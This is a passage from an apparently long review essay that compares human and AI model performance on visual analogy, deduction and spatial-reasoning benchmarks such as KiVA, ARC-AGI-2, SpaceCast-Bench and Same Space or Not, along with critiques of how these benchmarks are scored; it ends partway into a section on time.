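Because all 30 people answered the same questions, Lin could tell which ones were hard for people. The two models were right in 22 of 38 attempts (58%) on the 19 questions that at least 80% of participants solved, and in 8 of 44 attempts (18%) on the 22 questions that fewer than 70% solved. MMR-Life doesn't allow this analysis because fewer than three students answered each question.

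*11PLUS-BENCH* suggests the same. Of its 402 puzzles, 241 were solved by all three participants and 46 by at most one. The 14 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, tended to do better on the puzzles that more people solved. Their overall scores were low, and the open models did no better than guessing.

*11PLUS-BENCH* then used features of each puzzle, such as the number of lines in a pattern, to try to predict whether a given person or model would solve it. Complicated patterns in the answer options were the best sign that a person would fail. For most models, no feature predicted much. The predictions for people scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the contrast is weaker than the paper's conclusion that people's errors are highly predictable and models' errors are close to random.

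People saw each puzzle as one image containing the question and all the options. The team also found that OpenAI's models did about 4 points better on average when they received each picture separately, so testing them on the same single image may understate the models' ability.

### Unequal gaps and crossovers

Suppose people score 97.3% on one test and a model scores 90%. On another test, people score 80% and the model 50%. The gap is about 7 points on the first test and 30 on the second, so the model seems to have a special weakness on the second.

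A wider gap between people and the model on one test may not mean that the model is especially weak at what that test measures. On the first test, people score about 97% and the model 90%. On the second, people score 80% and the model 50%. Scores at different levels are often compared using odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. People's odds are about 36 to 1 on the first test and the model's are 9 to 1, while on the second they are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. People's odds are therefore about four times the model's on both tests. The wider gap on the second test could arise because that test is harder, since scores have much less room to differ near 100% or near chance.

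Real results have the same problem. On Wasi and colleagues' questions, the best model was 33 points behind people with answer options and 24 points behind without them, so the options seem to widen the gap. But the best model got 63% of the human score in both cases. Correcting for guessing increases the gap with options to 44 points. All of these figures are correct, but they support different conclusions about whether options matter.

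A crossover, in which models score above people on one kind of reasoning and below them on another, is stronger evidence. It can't be a product of the scale, because converting a test's scores to odds, or to any other scale that keeps them in order, leaves the same side ahead. It also rules out the explanation that models have less general ability than people and that spatial questions are harder. If one general ability decided every score, the same side would lead on every test. The three kinds of reasoning on which GPT-5 scored highest are the three on which the students scored lowest, on both the full test and the subset.

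This argument requires people to be better than models at spatial reasoning and worse at analogy. People lead by a wide margin on spatial reasoning. The models' lead on analogy depends on a single human score of 57.65%. If the students' true level were 68%, at the top of the margin of error, six of the eleven models that beat them would still be ahead. On deduction, the models' lead is too small to establish a crossover.

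The argument also requires the test to be equally fair to people and models, but answer options made from models' mistakes probably mislead models more than people. This could create a crossover where none existed. By the estimate above, these options lowered GPT-5's spatial reasoning score by about 17 points at most, far less than its deficit. A direct check would be to swap the methods, with spatial options sampled by rule and analogy options made from models' mistakes, and see whether the crossover remains.

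## Are models really good at analogy and deduction on images?

On MMR-Life, GPT-5 answered 79% of the analogy questions and 80% of the deduction questions correctly, more than the students did. But a model can reach the right option in ways that need very little analogy or deduction.

### Resemblance and relation

Things can be alike in their attributes or in how they relate to other things. A lemon and a tennis ball are both small, yellow and roughly round. A lid and a roof look different, but a lid covers a pot as a roof covers a house. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) calls these attribute similarity and relational similarity, and argues that the programs researchers use to measure how alike two images are capture almost only attribute similarity.

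Of MMR-Life's three analogy tasks, only the one with animals clearly requires a model to carry over a relation. Matching trainers or paintings may only require judging how alike they look. The published scores combine the three tasks, so GPT-5 could have scored 79% by matching styles very well and handling relations only moderately well. Even the animal task may depend less on the pictures than it seems. Once a model has recognised a shark, an oyster and a bear, it can do the rest in words, because texts describe what these animals eat.

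*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models match pictures by their objects or by the relation between those objects, using a task from research on children and apes. The model sees two pictures that share a made-up name, such as XXX. One might show three circles (small, large, small) and the other three triangles in the same order of sizes. The model then chooses which of two new pictures is also an XXX. One shows three green squares in the small-large-small order, so it has the pattern but none of the objects. The other reuses a circle and triangles from the first two pictures but breaks the pattern. Young children tend to choose the familiar objects, and adults the pattern. Neither answer is wrong, so the task measures preference rather than accuracy.

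When they had to answer at once, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32%. When prompted to think step by step, Haiku chose it 100% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 83%. Larger open models also chose the pattern more often. The smallest Gemma 4 model chose it 26% of the time and the largest 100%.

The strongest models of 2026 can therefore match pictures by relation rather than by resemblance, even with meaningless shapes. But the relation here is easy to put into words, and the pictures are very clean. When the relation was "same number of objects", GPT-5.4 chose it 82.5% of the time. Small random variations in colour and size, too slight to change what anyone would call the objects, cut the score of one of the smaller Gemma models from about 75% to about 50%. A larger Gemma model fell only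 from about 100% to 92%.

Relations also seem easier to find in representations of words than in representations of pictures. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) used 15,455 word analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models and vision models each turned the 746 concepts in them into vectors, the vision models by averaging over images of each concept. The right answer was among the ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time with every text model, and less than 45% of the time with every vision model. The analogies favour text models, since a photograph of London doesn't show which country it is in, but MMR-Life's animal question relies on the same kind of fact.

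### Analogies that a three-year-old can solve

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem et al., 2024) tests relations that don't depend on factual knowledge. Each question shows an everyday object before and after a change, such as a toy that doubles in size, then asks about the same change in a different object. The final version, published at ICLR 2025, has 4,300 of these changes. Young children can handle 1,400 of them, and the other 2,900 are too hard for children under seven.

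A question has three stages:

1. The model says what changed, for example size and not colour.
2. It says how that changed, for example that the toy became bigger.
3. It sees three before-and-after pairs of a new object and picks the one with the same change.

Every stage also has a "doesn't apply" option. A model that fails the first stage skips the second but still does the third, because it might find the answer without being able to name the change.

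The first version compared GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, models from 2023 and 2024, with 40 adults and 20 children aged three to seven. The final version had 250 adults and 42 children and added OpenAI's o1.

| Kind of change | The changes | How the three original models did |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | The object turns red, green or blue | Better than on any other kind |
| Size | It becomes twice or half as big | GPT-4V did fairly well, while the other two could not apply the rule |
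| Number | One or two objects appear or disappear | Weak at saying how the number changed and at applying the rule |
| Rotation | It makes a quarter or half turn | Weak at the same two stages |
| Reflection | It flips into its mirror image | Weak at the same two stages |

The models failed mostly at the later stages of the task. GPT-4V and MANTIS were better than the children at noticing that an object's colour or orientation had changed, but they did worse when they had to say how it had changed, and worse still when they had to apply the change. The children and adults did well at all three stages and on all five kinds of change, though the children found rotation slightly harder.

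Changes in colour and size were easy for GPT-4V, but changes in number, rotation and reflection were hard. Adults were about equally accurate on all of them, but GPT-4V tended to make more mistakes on the changes that took adults longer. Across the 14 specific changes, the correlation between adults' response times and GPT-4V's errors was 0.78 for naming the change and 0.63 for applying it.

Yiu and colleagues tested several explanations. One was that models confuse pictures that arrive together in a single image. When o1 received the pictures separately, it did better on colour, size and number but not on rotation or reflection. Another was that models fail to name the rule and so have nothing to apply, but giving them the correct answer to the previous stage helped little with the three hard kinds of change. A vision model trained without any language also did better on colour and size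 than on number and space, so language can't be the whole cause of the pattern.

Some newer models do better on the test. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 700 KiVA questions in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. The scores are percentages.

| | What changed | How it changed | Applying the change | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 76.0 |
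| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3 | 81.0 | 39.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 35.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually describe the change but picked the right picture out of three only 39% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not have this problem. A written hint about the change, from a separate detection step, raised Claude's accuracy to 57%. Das and colleagues don't report separate scores for each kind of change, and KiVA is public, so the models may have seen it in training.

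Rotation was still hard for other models in 2026. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked nine open models to pick, from four pictures, the one that showed a given image upside down. They scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave models and children the same six tasks. The models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentences and arithmetic, but all of them were near chance on mental rotation. They also did poorly on matrix puzzles, a classic form of visual analogy in which you complete a grid of patterns.

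KiVA's questions require comparing separate pictures, and models failed when the relation between the pictures was a rotation or a reflection. This is also evidence that the models' problems go beyond fitting together pictures of one scene.

### Exam questions in words and in pictures

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected 9,794 four-option questions from China's civil service exams for *Human-Aligned Bench*. Exam-preparation websites record how many of their users get each question right, so every question has a human baseline.

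There are four types of question. Analogy questions ask which things are related in the same way as the ones given. Definition questions give a definition and ask which case fits it. Logic questions ask what follows from an argument or whether it is valid. Visual questions ask, for example, for the next figure in a series or the box that a flat pattern folds into. Only the 2,759 visual questions use images.

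The table groups the questions by how many people answered them correctly and gives the scores of an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, on each group. It leaves out the hardest group, which has only 106 questions, but the last row includes those questions.

| Share of people who were right | Analogy | Definition | Logic | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 88.7 | 96.3 | 94.8 | 36.0 |
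| 60–80% | 74.4 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 29.5 |
| 40–60% | 65.9 | 84.3 | 76.0 | 27.7 |
| 20–40% | 54.9 | 66.7 | 61.6 | 24.1 |
| All questions | 74.3 | 90.3 | 85.8 | 30.2 |

On the three text question types, Gemini's accuracy is within or above the human range in every row. On the visual type, all 12 models scored between 25% and 30%, so none did much better than guessing. Gemini scored 36% on the visual questions that at least 80% of people got right. On the text questions, DeepSeek-R1, which can't take images, scored 84.2%, slightly above Gemini's 83.4%. This suggests that the skill comes from the language model and depends little on training on pictures.

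Of the three text types, every model also did worst on analogy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models were especially good at it.

The test can't show whether the images caused the low scores, because no type of question appears in both text and image form. Some of the visual questions, such as the folding ones, are plainly spatial. The exam questions are also public, so the models may have seen some of the text ones, with explanations, during training.

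### Grids made of digits

ARC-AGI-2 is the best-known test of abstract analogy. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new input. In a simple example that Das and colleagues made up, the holes inside a blue shape turn yellow and everything else stays the same. Real puzzles usually combine several such rules. Noticing a resemblance helps little, because the solver has to produce the whole output grid rather than choose from options, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

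Models improved very quickly on the ARC-AGI-2 test. In the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), François Chollet, creator of the original ARC test, and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Das and colleagues give 6.5% for o3 at its high reasoning setting on the public questions, along with 16.0% for Grok 4 and 18.3% for GPT-5 Pro. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

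Models usually get these visual puzzles as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9 and each row as a line of digits. All the prompts that Das and colleagues print take this form. A model that reads a grid this way uses no vision encoder and loses no detail to image resizing, so blur can't make it confuse colours or miscount cells. If GPT-6.2 Astra received its grids in the usual form, its score is strong evidence about abstract reasoning but very weak evidence about vision.

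ARC scores are still evidence about one kind of spatial reasoning. Das and colleagues sorted the rules in ARC puzzles into 22 patterns, which include reflecting or rotating a shape, drawing a line until it hits a wall, and letting objects fall until something stops them. A solver that gets 95.8% of such puzzles right must be able to work out where things end up. GPT-4V failed at rotation when the object was a toy in a photograph, but a solver can now rotate a grid of digits exactly.

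Models benefited from help with reading the grid even when the input was text. Das and colleagues used a program to find the separate objects in each grid and the holes in them, then gave the model hints about the likely rule. Their system scored 24.4% with the hints and 17.5% without them. Minegishi and colleagues also found a link between their own test and ARC-AGI-1, the earlier version of the test. In open models, they located the attention units that favour the shared pattern over the shared objects. Disabling these units lowered ARC-AGI-1 performance more than disabling random ones did.

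### Deduction from a picture

MMR-Life's deduction score doesn't distinguish errors in reading the pictures from errors in reasoning. A cleaner test would state the rule, show the picture, and separately check whether the model can read the picture.

*VisAnalog* (Li, Chickering and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 617 questions about photographs. A program edits a photograph in up to four steps, by zooming in, swapping two quarters, rotating, flipping or shifting the colours. In the main task, which is an analogy, the model sees the photograph before and after the edits, then a second photograph, and answers a question about how the second would look after the same edits, such as whether the writing on an aircraft would be upside down. In another version, the model gets the exact list of edits instead of the example, which makes the question a deduction. In a third, it sees the second photograph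 already edited and only has to read off the answer.

These are the percentages for InternVL3.5-38B, an open model from 2025. Guessing would give 25%.

| Number of edits | Works out the rule and applies it | Gets the rule and applies it | Sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 21.7 | 62.4 | 77.7 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 80.0 |

The model got about one question in five wrong even when it was shown the finished picture. Its accuracy fell another 10 points when it had to apply a known rule with one edit, and 27 points with four. It fell a further 20 to 41 points when the model had to work out the rule from an example. Deduction therefore lowered accuracy less than working out the rule did, except at four edits, where the two drops were equal, and its effect grew with the number of edits. Qwen3-VL-8B showed much the same pattern.

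People scored 100% on the main task with one edit and 90% with two, three or four, but these scores are based on only ten questions for each number of edits. The best commercial model of the six, o3, fell from 77.4% with one edit to 30.7% with four.

Stating the rule helped far more here than in KiVA, perhaps because the answers were in words. A model can reason that a vertical flip turns writing upside down without imagining the flipped picture, but in KiVA's last stage it has to recognise that picture.

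*VRIQ* (2026) checks whether models, including newer ones, correctly describe each of 209 IQ-style puzzles, which separates reading a puzzle from solving it. Claude Opus 5 described 85.6% of them correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.7%. The older GPT-4o managed 92.3%, so the newer models' better reasoning didn't bring better descriptions. Even when the description was correct, the strongest models got about 9% to 12% of the answers wrong. A model that described 85% of the puzzles correctly and solved 90% of those would get about 76% right that way, losing 15 points to faulty descriptions and about 9 to faulty reasoning. Errors in deduction account for only part of those 9 points, because the puzzles require finding a rule as well as applying it.

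Other error counts show a similar pattern. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) sorted the errors on several sets of abstract puzzles. Perception errors were the largest group overall, making up 76% and 69% of errors in two set-ups on the ACRE set. Deduction errors made up 2% and 11% in one pair of set-ups and none in another. Fixing the perception errors turned some of them into reasoning errors, however, because misreading a puzzle can hide mistakes the model would have made in reasoning about it. On the questions in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), the reasoning errors were mostly choosing the wrong rule and inventing inferences, and less often skipping steps or getting the arithmetic wrong.

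### Kind of reasoning or content?

Models' analogy scores run from near chance to 100%, and much of the difference comes from what the analogy is about, which is evidence against a general strength in analogy. Models do well when they can turn the relevant part of the picture into words or symbols without losing information, as with the name of an animal or painter, the order small-large-small, or the digits of a grid. They do badly when the answer depends on something they have to measure from the image, such as which way a toy turned. The strength of the model also matters, since GPT-5.4-mini failed to choose a pattern that GPT-5.4 chose every time.

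Deduction depends on the content in a similar way. Models are good at drawing conclusions from correct premises, but they often misread the picture that the premises come from, and each further step of reasoning about an imagined picture makes an error more likely. MMR-Life's deduction questions mostly involve things that a model can count or name, and they need only short chains of reasoning.

The crossover between people and models on MMR-Life probably depends partly on how questions are categorized. KiVA's rotation questions count as analogy, while MMR-Life's questions about how far a camera turned count as spatial reasoning. If MMR-Life's analogy category had included questions like KiVA's, the models' lead over the students would probably have been smaller.

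## Which spatial problems do the newest models still fail?

MMR-Life gives only one spatial score, and its models are from 2024 and 2025. Several tests from 2026 use newer models and separate spatial problems by what they demand. Four demands matter most:

1. Reading a visible relation. A photograph shows a soap bottle beside a tap. Does anything hide part of the bottle?
2. Taking another viewpoint. A photograph shows a chair, a desk and a lamp. If you sat in the chair facing the desk, would the lamp be on your left or your right?
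3. Combining several views. One photograph shows a bookcase and a door, and another shows the same door and a bed. In which direction is the bed from the bookcase?
4. Predicting a change. A computer mouse lies on a table, and someone moves the table two metres to the left. Where is the mouse now, relative to a bottle on the windowsill?

One question can involve several of these demands. If no photograph shows both the table and the bottle, you have to combine views before you can predict anything.

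### Three tests and their overall scores

*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 3,862 questions of 16 types, based on 3D scans of 182 real rooms, so a program could calculate the right answers from the geometry. Some questions are about the room as it is, and others are about the room after one object moves or disappears, or after the whole layout turns around the camera. The pictures show only the room before the change. Twelve volunteers scored 87.2%, and the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. Random guessing gives 25.9%.

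*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 sets of four views of computer-generated rooms. Three views show the same room, and the fourth shows it after an edit, such as a turned chair or a missing ball. The model has to pick the edited view without knowing what kind of edit to look for. Ten people scored 83.3% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 39.7%. The other five models scored between 14.3% and 24.2%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

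For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues wrote 522 questions about photographs and video clips. The pictures imply the answers but don't show them directly, as with whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against a list of required points. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Only 176 of the questions concern physical and spatial matters, and on those people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra again scored 53.6%. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell to 6.6%, so it could rarely answer from the wording alone.

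Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of 3,466 questions, and all reviewers had to agree on every answer. Cao and colleagues threw out any question that reviewers found ambiguous. Both filters remove questions that confuse people, which raises the human scores and probably widens the gap between humans and models a little.

### Reading one picture

Models do fairly well on visible relations that are easy to put into words. One type of SpaceCast question shows a single photograph and asks which objects would move if you moved another, such as the things standing on a table if you moved the table. Qwen3.7-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, got 80.4% of these right, and GPT-5.6 Luna got 74.2%. Across the distance questions, most of which need several pictures, the two models scored 51.4% and 40.9%.

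The newest models do badly when the answer depends on size or depth. In Guo and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers from 24 models, misjudged size or fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about whether things fit or work together, and 56% of the failures on questions about what is within reach. The strongest models differ a lot on reach. In one run, GPT-6 Astra answered about 6 of the 27 questions correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 about 16.

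*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a post by Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, gives some sample questions. One is whether two more books would fit on a long library shelf shown in a photograph. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered no on all three tries. Another question is which way the wind is blowing in a photograph of a striped flag. It is blowing towards the camera, but all three models answered every time that it was blowing from right to left across the frame, which describes the direction in the flat picture rather than in the scene.

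Models still mistake objects that overlap in a picture for objects that are lined up in space, even when they can inspect the picture over many steps. Guo and colleagues gave models this ability by running them in agent software, Claude Code and Codex. Failures across four setups fell from 944 to 759, mostly because the models noticed details they had missed before, but failures of this kind only fell from 102 to 101. Zooming in on a photograph enlarges details but adds no information about depth.

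### Taking another viewpoint

The SpaceCast questions about direction use three frames of reference: compass directions, the camera's left and right, or the position of an object in the room ("imagine you are the chair and facing the desk"). These are the average scores, in percent, over questions with and without a change to the room.

| | Compass | Camera | Object in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
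| Qwen3.7-Plus | 58.4 | 53.9 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9 | 45.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.7 | 39.3 | 16.2 |

All three models did worst when they had to answer from an object's position. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, did much worse than guessing, which suggests that it often answered from the camera's position instead.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* has 50 questions about what someone elsewhere in the scene could see or reach. GPT-6 Astra got 44% of them right, Claude Opus 5.5 40% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 38%, each at its highest reasoning setting. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the three are effectively tied. Models usually take the right person's position but get the layout around that person wrong. Only 9% of the failures on these questions came from answering for the wrong viewpoint, while 28% came from misjudging which way something was facing, 23%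 from missing that an object blocked the line of sight, and 19% from mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space.

### Combining several views

In one question from *Same Space or Not*, views B and D show a basketball on the floor, but A and C don't. In C, the ball's spot is outside the frame, so the ball could still be there. In A, that spot is visible and empty, so A is the edited view. You can't find the answer by looking for the picture that differs most, because C also lacks the ball.

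View C is a distractor, an unedited view that seems to have changed. Cao and colleagues designed these views after seeing which ones misled earlier models, so a model can score well below 25%, as on MMR-Life's spatial questions. To check that appearance alone doesn't give the answer away, they had 17 vision encoders pick the view least similar to the rest. The encoders scored between 16.9% and 21.7%.

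The percentage scores depend heavily on the kind of edit. The last column counts only the correct choices that GPT-6 Astra Pro also justified with a real and sufficient piece of evidence.

| Edit | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | With valid evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places | 101 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 85.2 |
| An object's identity or look changes | 101 | 97.0 | 83.2 | 78.2 |
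| The room becomes its mirror image | 101 | 95.1 | 64.4 | 56.4 |
| An object disappears | 101 | 98.0 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| An object moves | 250 | 71.6 | 27.2 | 20.4 |
| An object turns | 346 | 76.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

GPT-6 Astra Pro nearly matched people when two objects swapped places, since the model can solve that by listing which object stands where. It was 69 points behind people when an object turned by 30 to 90 degrees. A chair looks different from every camera position even if it hasn't turned, so to detect a turn the model has to work out which way the chair faces relative to the room in each view and compare the results.

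About 60% of the questions involve turned or moved objects, which lowers the overall score. If each kind of edit counted equally, GPT-6 Astra Pro would score about 56% and people 89%, narrowing the gap from 44 points to 33.

GPT-6 Astra Pro can spot most changes when the pictures are easy to compare, but it struggles to compare a scene across very different angles. When Cao and colleagues replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view in a development set of 100 questions, the model got every question about swapped or missing objects right, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%.

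### What helped with the odd view

Cao and colleagues tried several kinds of help on 100 selected questions, again with GPT-6 Astra Pro. The scores are percentages.

| Help | Right view | With valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 |
| Advice on comparing views | 40 | 23 |
| The same advice, and an instruction to describe the room first | 37 | 29 |
| A list of the six kinds of edit | 44 | 32 |
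| The advice and the list | 48 | 34 |
| Building a 3D reconstruction of the room | 47 | 34 |
| The advice and exact camera data | 61 | 48 |

The first row makes the others look better than they are. The team chose the 100 questions partly by how GPT-6 Astra Pro had already answered them, including 76 it had got wrong, and used those answers as the starting score instead of running the model again. At its usual accuracy for each kind of edit, the model would have got about 54 right, so a second attempt without any help might also have scored well above 24%.

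The camera data, which give the position, angle and lens of each camera, did help. With them, the model found 14 of the 20 moved objects (70%, against 27% on the full test), all with valid evidence. It also found 7 of 18 turned objects (39%, against 7%). With advice alone, it found 20% of the moved objects. The exact camera positions let the model calculate how much of an apparent movement is due to the camera.

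Training helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much weaker open model from early 2025. It scored 21.9% on 201 questions about rooms that were not in its training set, and 33.3% after fine-tuning on 700 questions with their answers. That is only slightly more than the 29.4% it would get by always choosing the most common answer letter. When the training examples also explained what had changed and which views showed the change, the score rose to 41.8%, and from 32.8% to 58.2% on questions about turned objects. The difference between the two training methods could still be chance, since the team trained only one model with each.

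The trained model's answers also depended on the order of the views. The researchers showed it each question four times, with the views in a different order each time. Its average accuracy was 38.9%, but it got only 11.9% of the questions right in all four orders. A model that had found the edited view would choose it wherever it appeared.

Results on SpaceCast are another sign that models combine views poorly. Most of its questions use two main photographs, each showing some of the relevant objects, and a series of linking views that Li, Su and colleagues call essential. But removing the linking views lowered the average score of six models only from 39.9% to 34.6% on compass directions, and by less than 2 points on the other two frames of reference. A model that made full use of these views would probably lose far more.

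### Predicting a change

These are the SpaceCast scores in percent, first for the room as it is and then for the two kinds of change. SpatialLadder is an open model that its developers fine-tuned for spatial questions.

| | Room as it is | One object changes | Whole room turns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.1 | 45.3 | 69.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.8 | 43.2 | 66.6 | 55.3 |
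| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.9 | 33.7 | 22.8 | 34.0 |
| SpatialLadder | 25.0 | 35.0 | 17.4 | 27.9 |
| Random guessing | 23.8 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 25.9 |

The best models do better at questions about turning a whole room than at questions about moving one table. When a room turns 90 degrees clockwise, every direction in it turns by the same amount, so a model that knows the lamp was north of the sofa can work out in words that it is now east. The model needs to know distances to work out the effect of moving one object. If a table moves 1.5 metres to the left, whether it ends up left or right of the sofa depends on how far apart they were. The model also has to account for anything that moves with the table. In one printed example, models missed that the mouse on the table would move too.

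The six models specialised for spatial reasoning scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, about the same as guessing. All 15 general models did better, including small ones such as Qwen3-VL-4B. Some of the specialised models scored far below chance when the whole room turned. They may have answered as if it had not turned, which is nearly always wrong. The options for a horizontal direction are 90 degrees apart, so the old direction is always one of them.

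Li, Su and colleagues also gave the models a written description of the room's 3D structure. This raised the commercial models' scores by 30.7 points on average, about as much as the 29-point gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and people. Open general models gained 10.9 points, and specialised ones lost 3.3. A bird's-eye picture of the room also helped the general models, but less than the text did. The stronger models could therefore predict the result of a change fairly well once they had the starting layout in words, but they had trouble working out that layout from photographs.

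Pictures of the room after the change helped much less. The team made them with image generators, which often deformed the object or left it out. In a sample of wrong answers the team checked, these faults were present in 80% of cases with one generator and 38% with the other.

Li, Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,249 questions of the same 16 types about other rooms. Its score on the test rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Its average on six other tests, including *VSI-Bench*, which uses videos of rooms, rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, so most of what it learned was specific to these types of question.

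### Floor plans and robots

On one spatial test, a model has caught up with people. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to draw the floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs of the inside. A score of 0 is a random baseline and 1 is a perfect plan. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 0.586, the same as the human score. Gemini 4 Argon had 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra had 0.497.

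Models improved quickly on *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025). The first version tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, and most models did no better than random. When the second version came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 was among the leaders with a score of 0.362.

The tie is less impressive than it sounds. The people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the two scores aren't comparable if those 12 were harder or easier than the rest. Their plans were also well short of perfect.

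The score mostly measures which rooms connect. Half of it is the Jaccard similarity between the connections in the model's plan (A) and in the real one (B):

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of connections that both plans have, divided by the number that at least one has. Suppose an apartment has doors from the hall to the kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, and from the kitchen to the living room. A model gets the first three right but connects the living room to the hall. The plans share three of five distinct connections, so J is 0.6. Another 30% of the score depends on how many doors each room has and how densely the rooms connect. The rest depends on the number of rooms, the number of doors and orientation. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page, a program calculates the score without comparing the drawings as images.

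The scoring program allows for rotations and reflections, so a plan that swaps left and right throughout gets the same score as the correct one, even though confused directions caused several of the failures on MMR-Life. An object's exact position and angle, which models often get wrong on *Same Space or Not*, also hardly affect the score.

Knowledge of typical homes could also help a lot. Bathrooms usually open onto a hall or a bedroom, and kitchens are often next to living rooms, so a model that recognised the rooms in the photographs could guess many of the connections without working out where the camera stood. The models also keep a notepad from one apartment to the next, and Andon Labs reports that the best ones use it to record typical layouts. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model worked out the layout from the pictures. Giving a model only the list of rooms would be a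 good control. Knowledge of typical homes doesn't help with *Same Space or Not*, because a chair turned by 45 degrees is as plausible as one that isn't.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 87%, more than any other leading model, on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial problems in 3D surroundings that is relevant to robots. It gives no human score, so it's unclear whether the model still trails people, or by how much.

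Models have also improved at finding the assembly mistake in a photograph of half-built IKEA furniture. GPT-6 Astra succeeds about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model in November 2025, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The task requires comparing a photograph with a known correct design, which is closer to spotting a swapped object than to judging an angle across views.

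### Where the leading models stand

| Test | People | Best model | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceCast-Bench | 87.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% |
| Same Space or Not | 83.3% | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 39.7% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, all questions | 93.1% | Gemini 4 Argon | 55.4% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 0.586 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| ERQA | not given | Gemini 4 Argon | 87% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Argon on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* comes from Scale Labs' leaderboard and is newer than the paper. The model's 1.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error of about 4 points.

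The SpaceCast result is the most out of date. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a smaller model that Google has since replaced several times, and the test included no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. Newer models do much better on other benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 55.4% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and 0.544 on Blueprint-Bench 2, compared with 32.6% and 0.336 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A current model would probably beat 58.0% on SpaceCast, perhaps by a lot.

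Five of the six models tested on *Same Space or Not* were a generation older than GPT-6 Astra Pro. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so even the best scores for OpenAI's models in the table and text above are for an older version. Claude Fable 5.2 has also replaced Fable 5 and 5.1. Newer versions don't always score higher, though. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 18.7% on *Same Space or Not*, slightly less than Gemini 3.5 Flash's 20.6%.

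GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on the spatial questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where people scored 94.9%, and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 7% on turned objects. These scores are hard to reconcile with a claim that Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, made in September 2026. He wrote that spatial reasoning had been one of the few areas where people were far ahead of computers, and that Astra had ended this lead (Sina, 2026). His claim is closer to the truth for floor plans and furniture. The most informative missing result is Gemini 4 Carbon's score on *Same Space or Not*, which would show whether the model that matches people at drawing apartments can also tell when a chair has turned.

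## Where do models go wrong about time?

Questions about time call on at least four abilities, and models are far from equally good at them.

1. Ordering events. A woman puts on her coat and picks up her keys. Which did she do first?
2. Judging duration. One photograph shows a building site with bare foundations, and another shows the same site with a roof. Did weeks, months or years pass between them?
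3. Locating an event. At what point in a two-minute kitchen video does the kettle boil?
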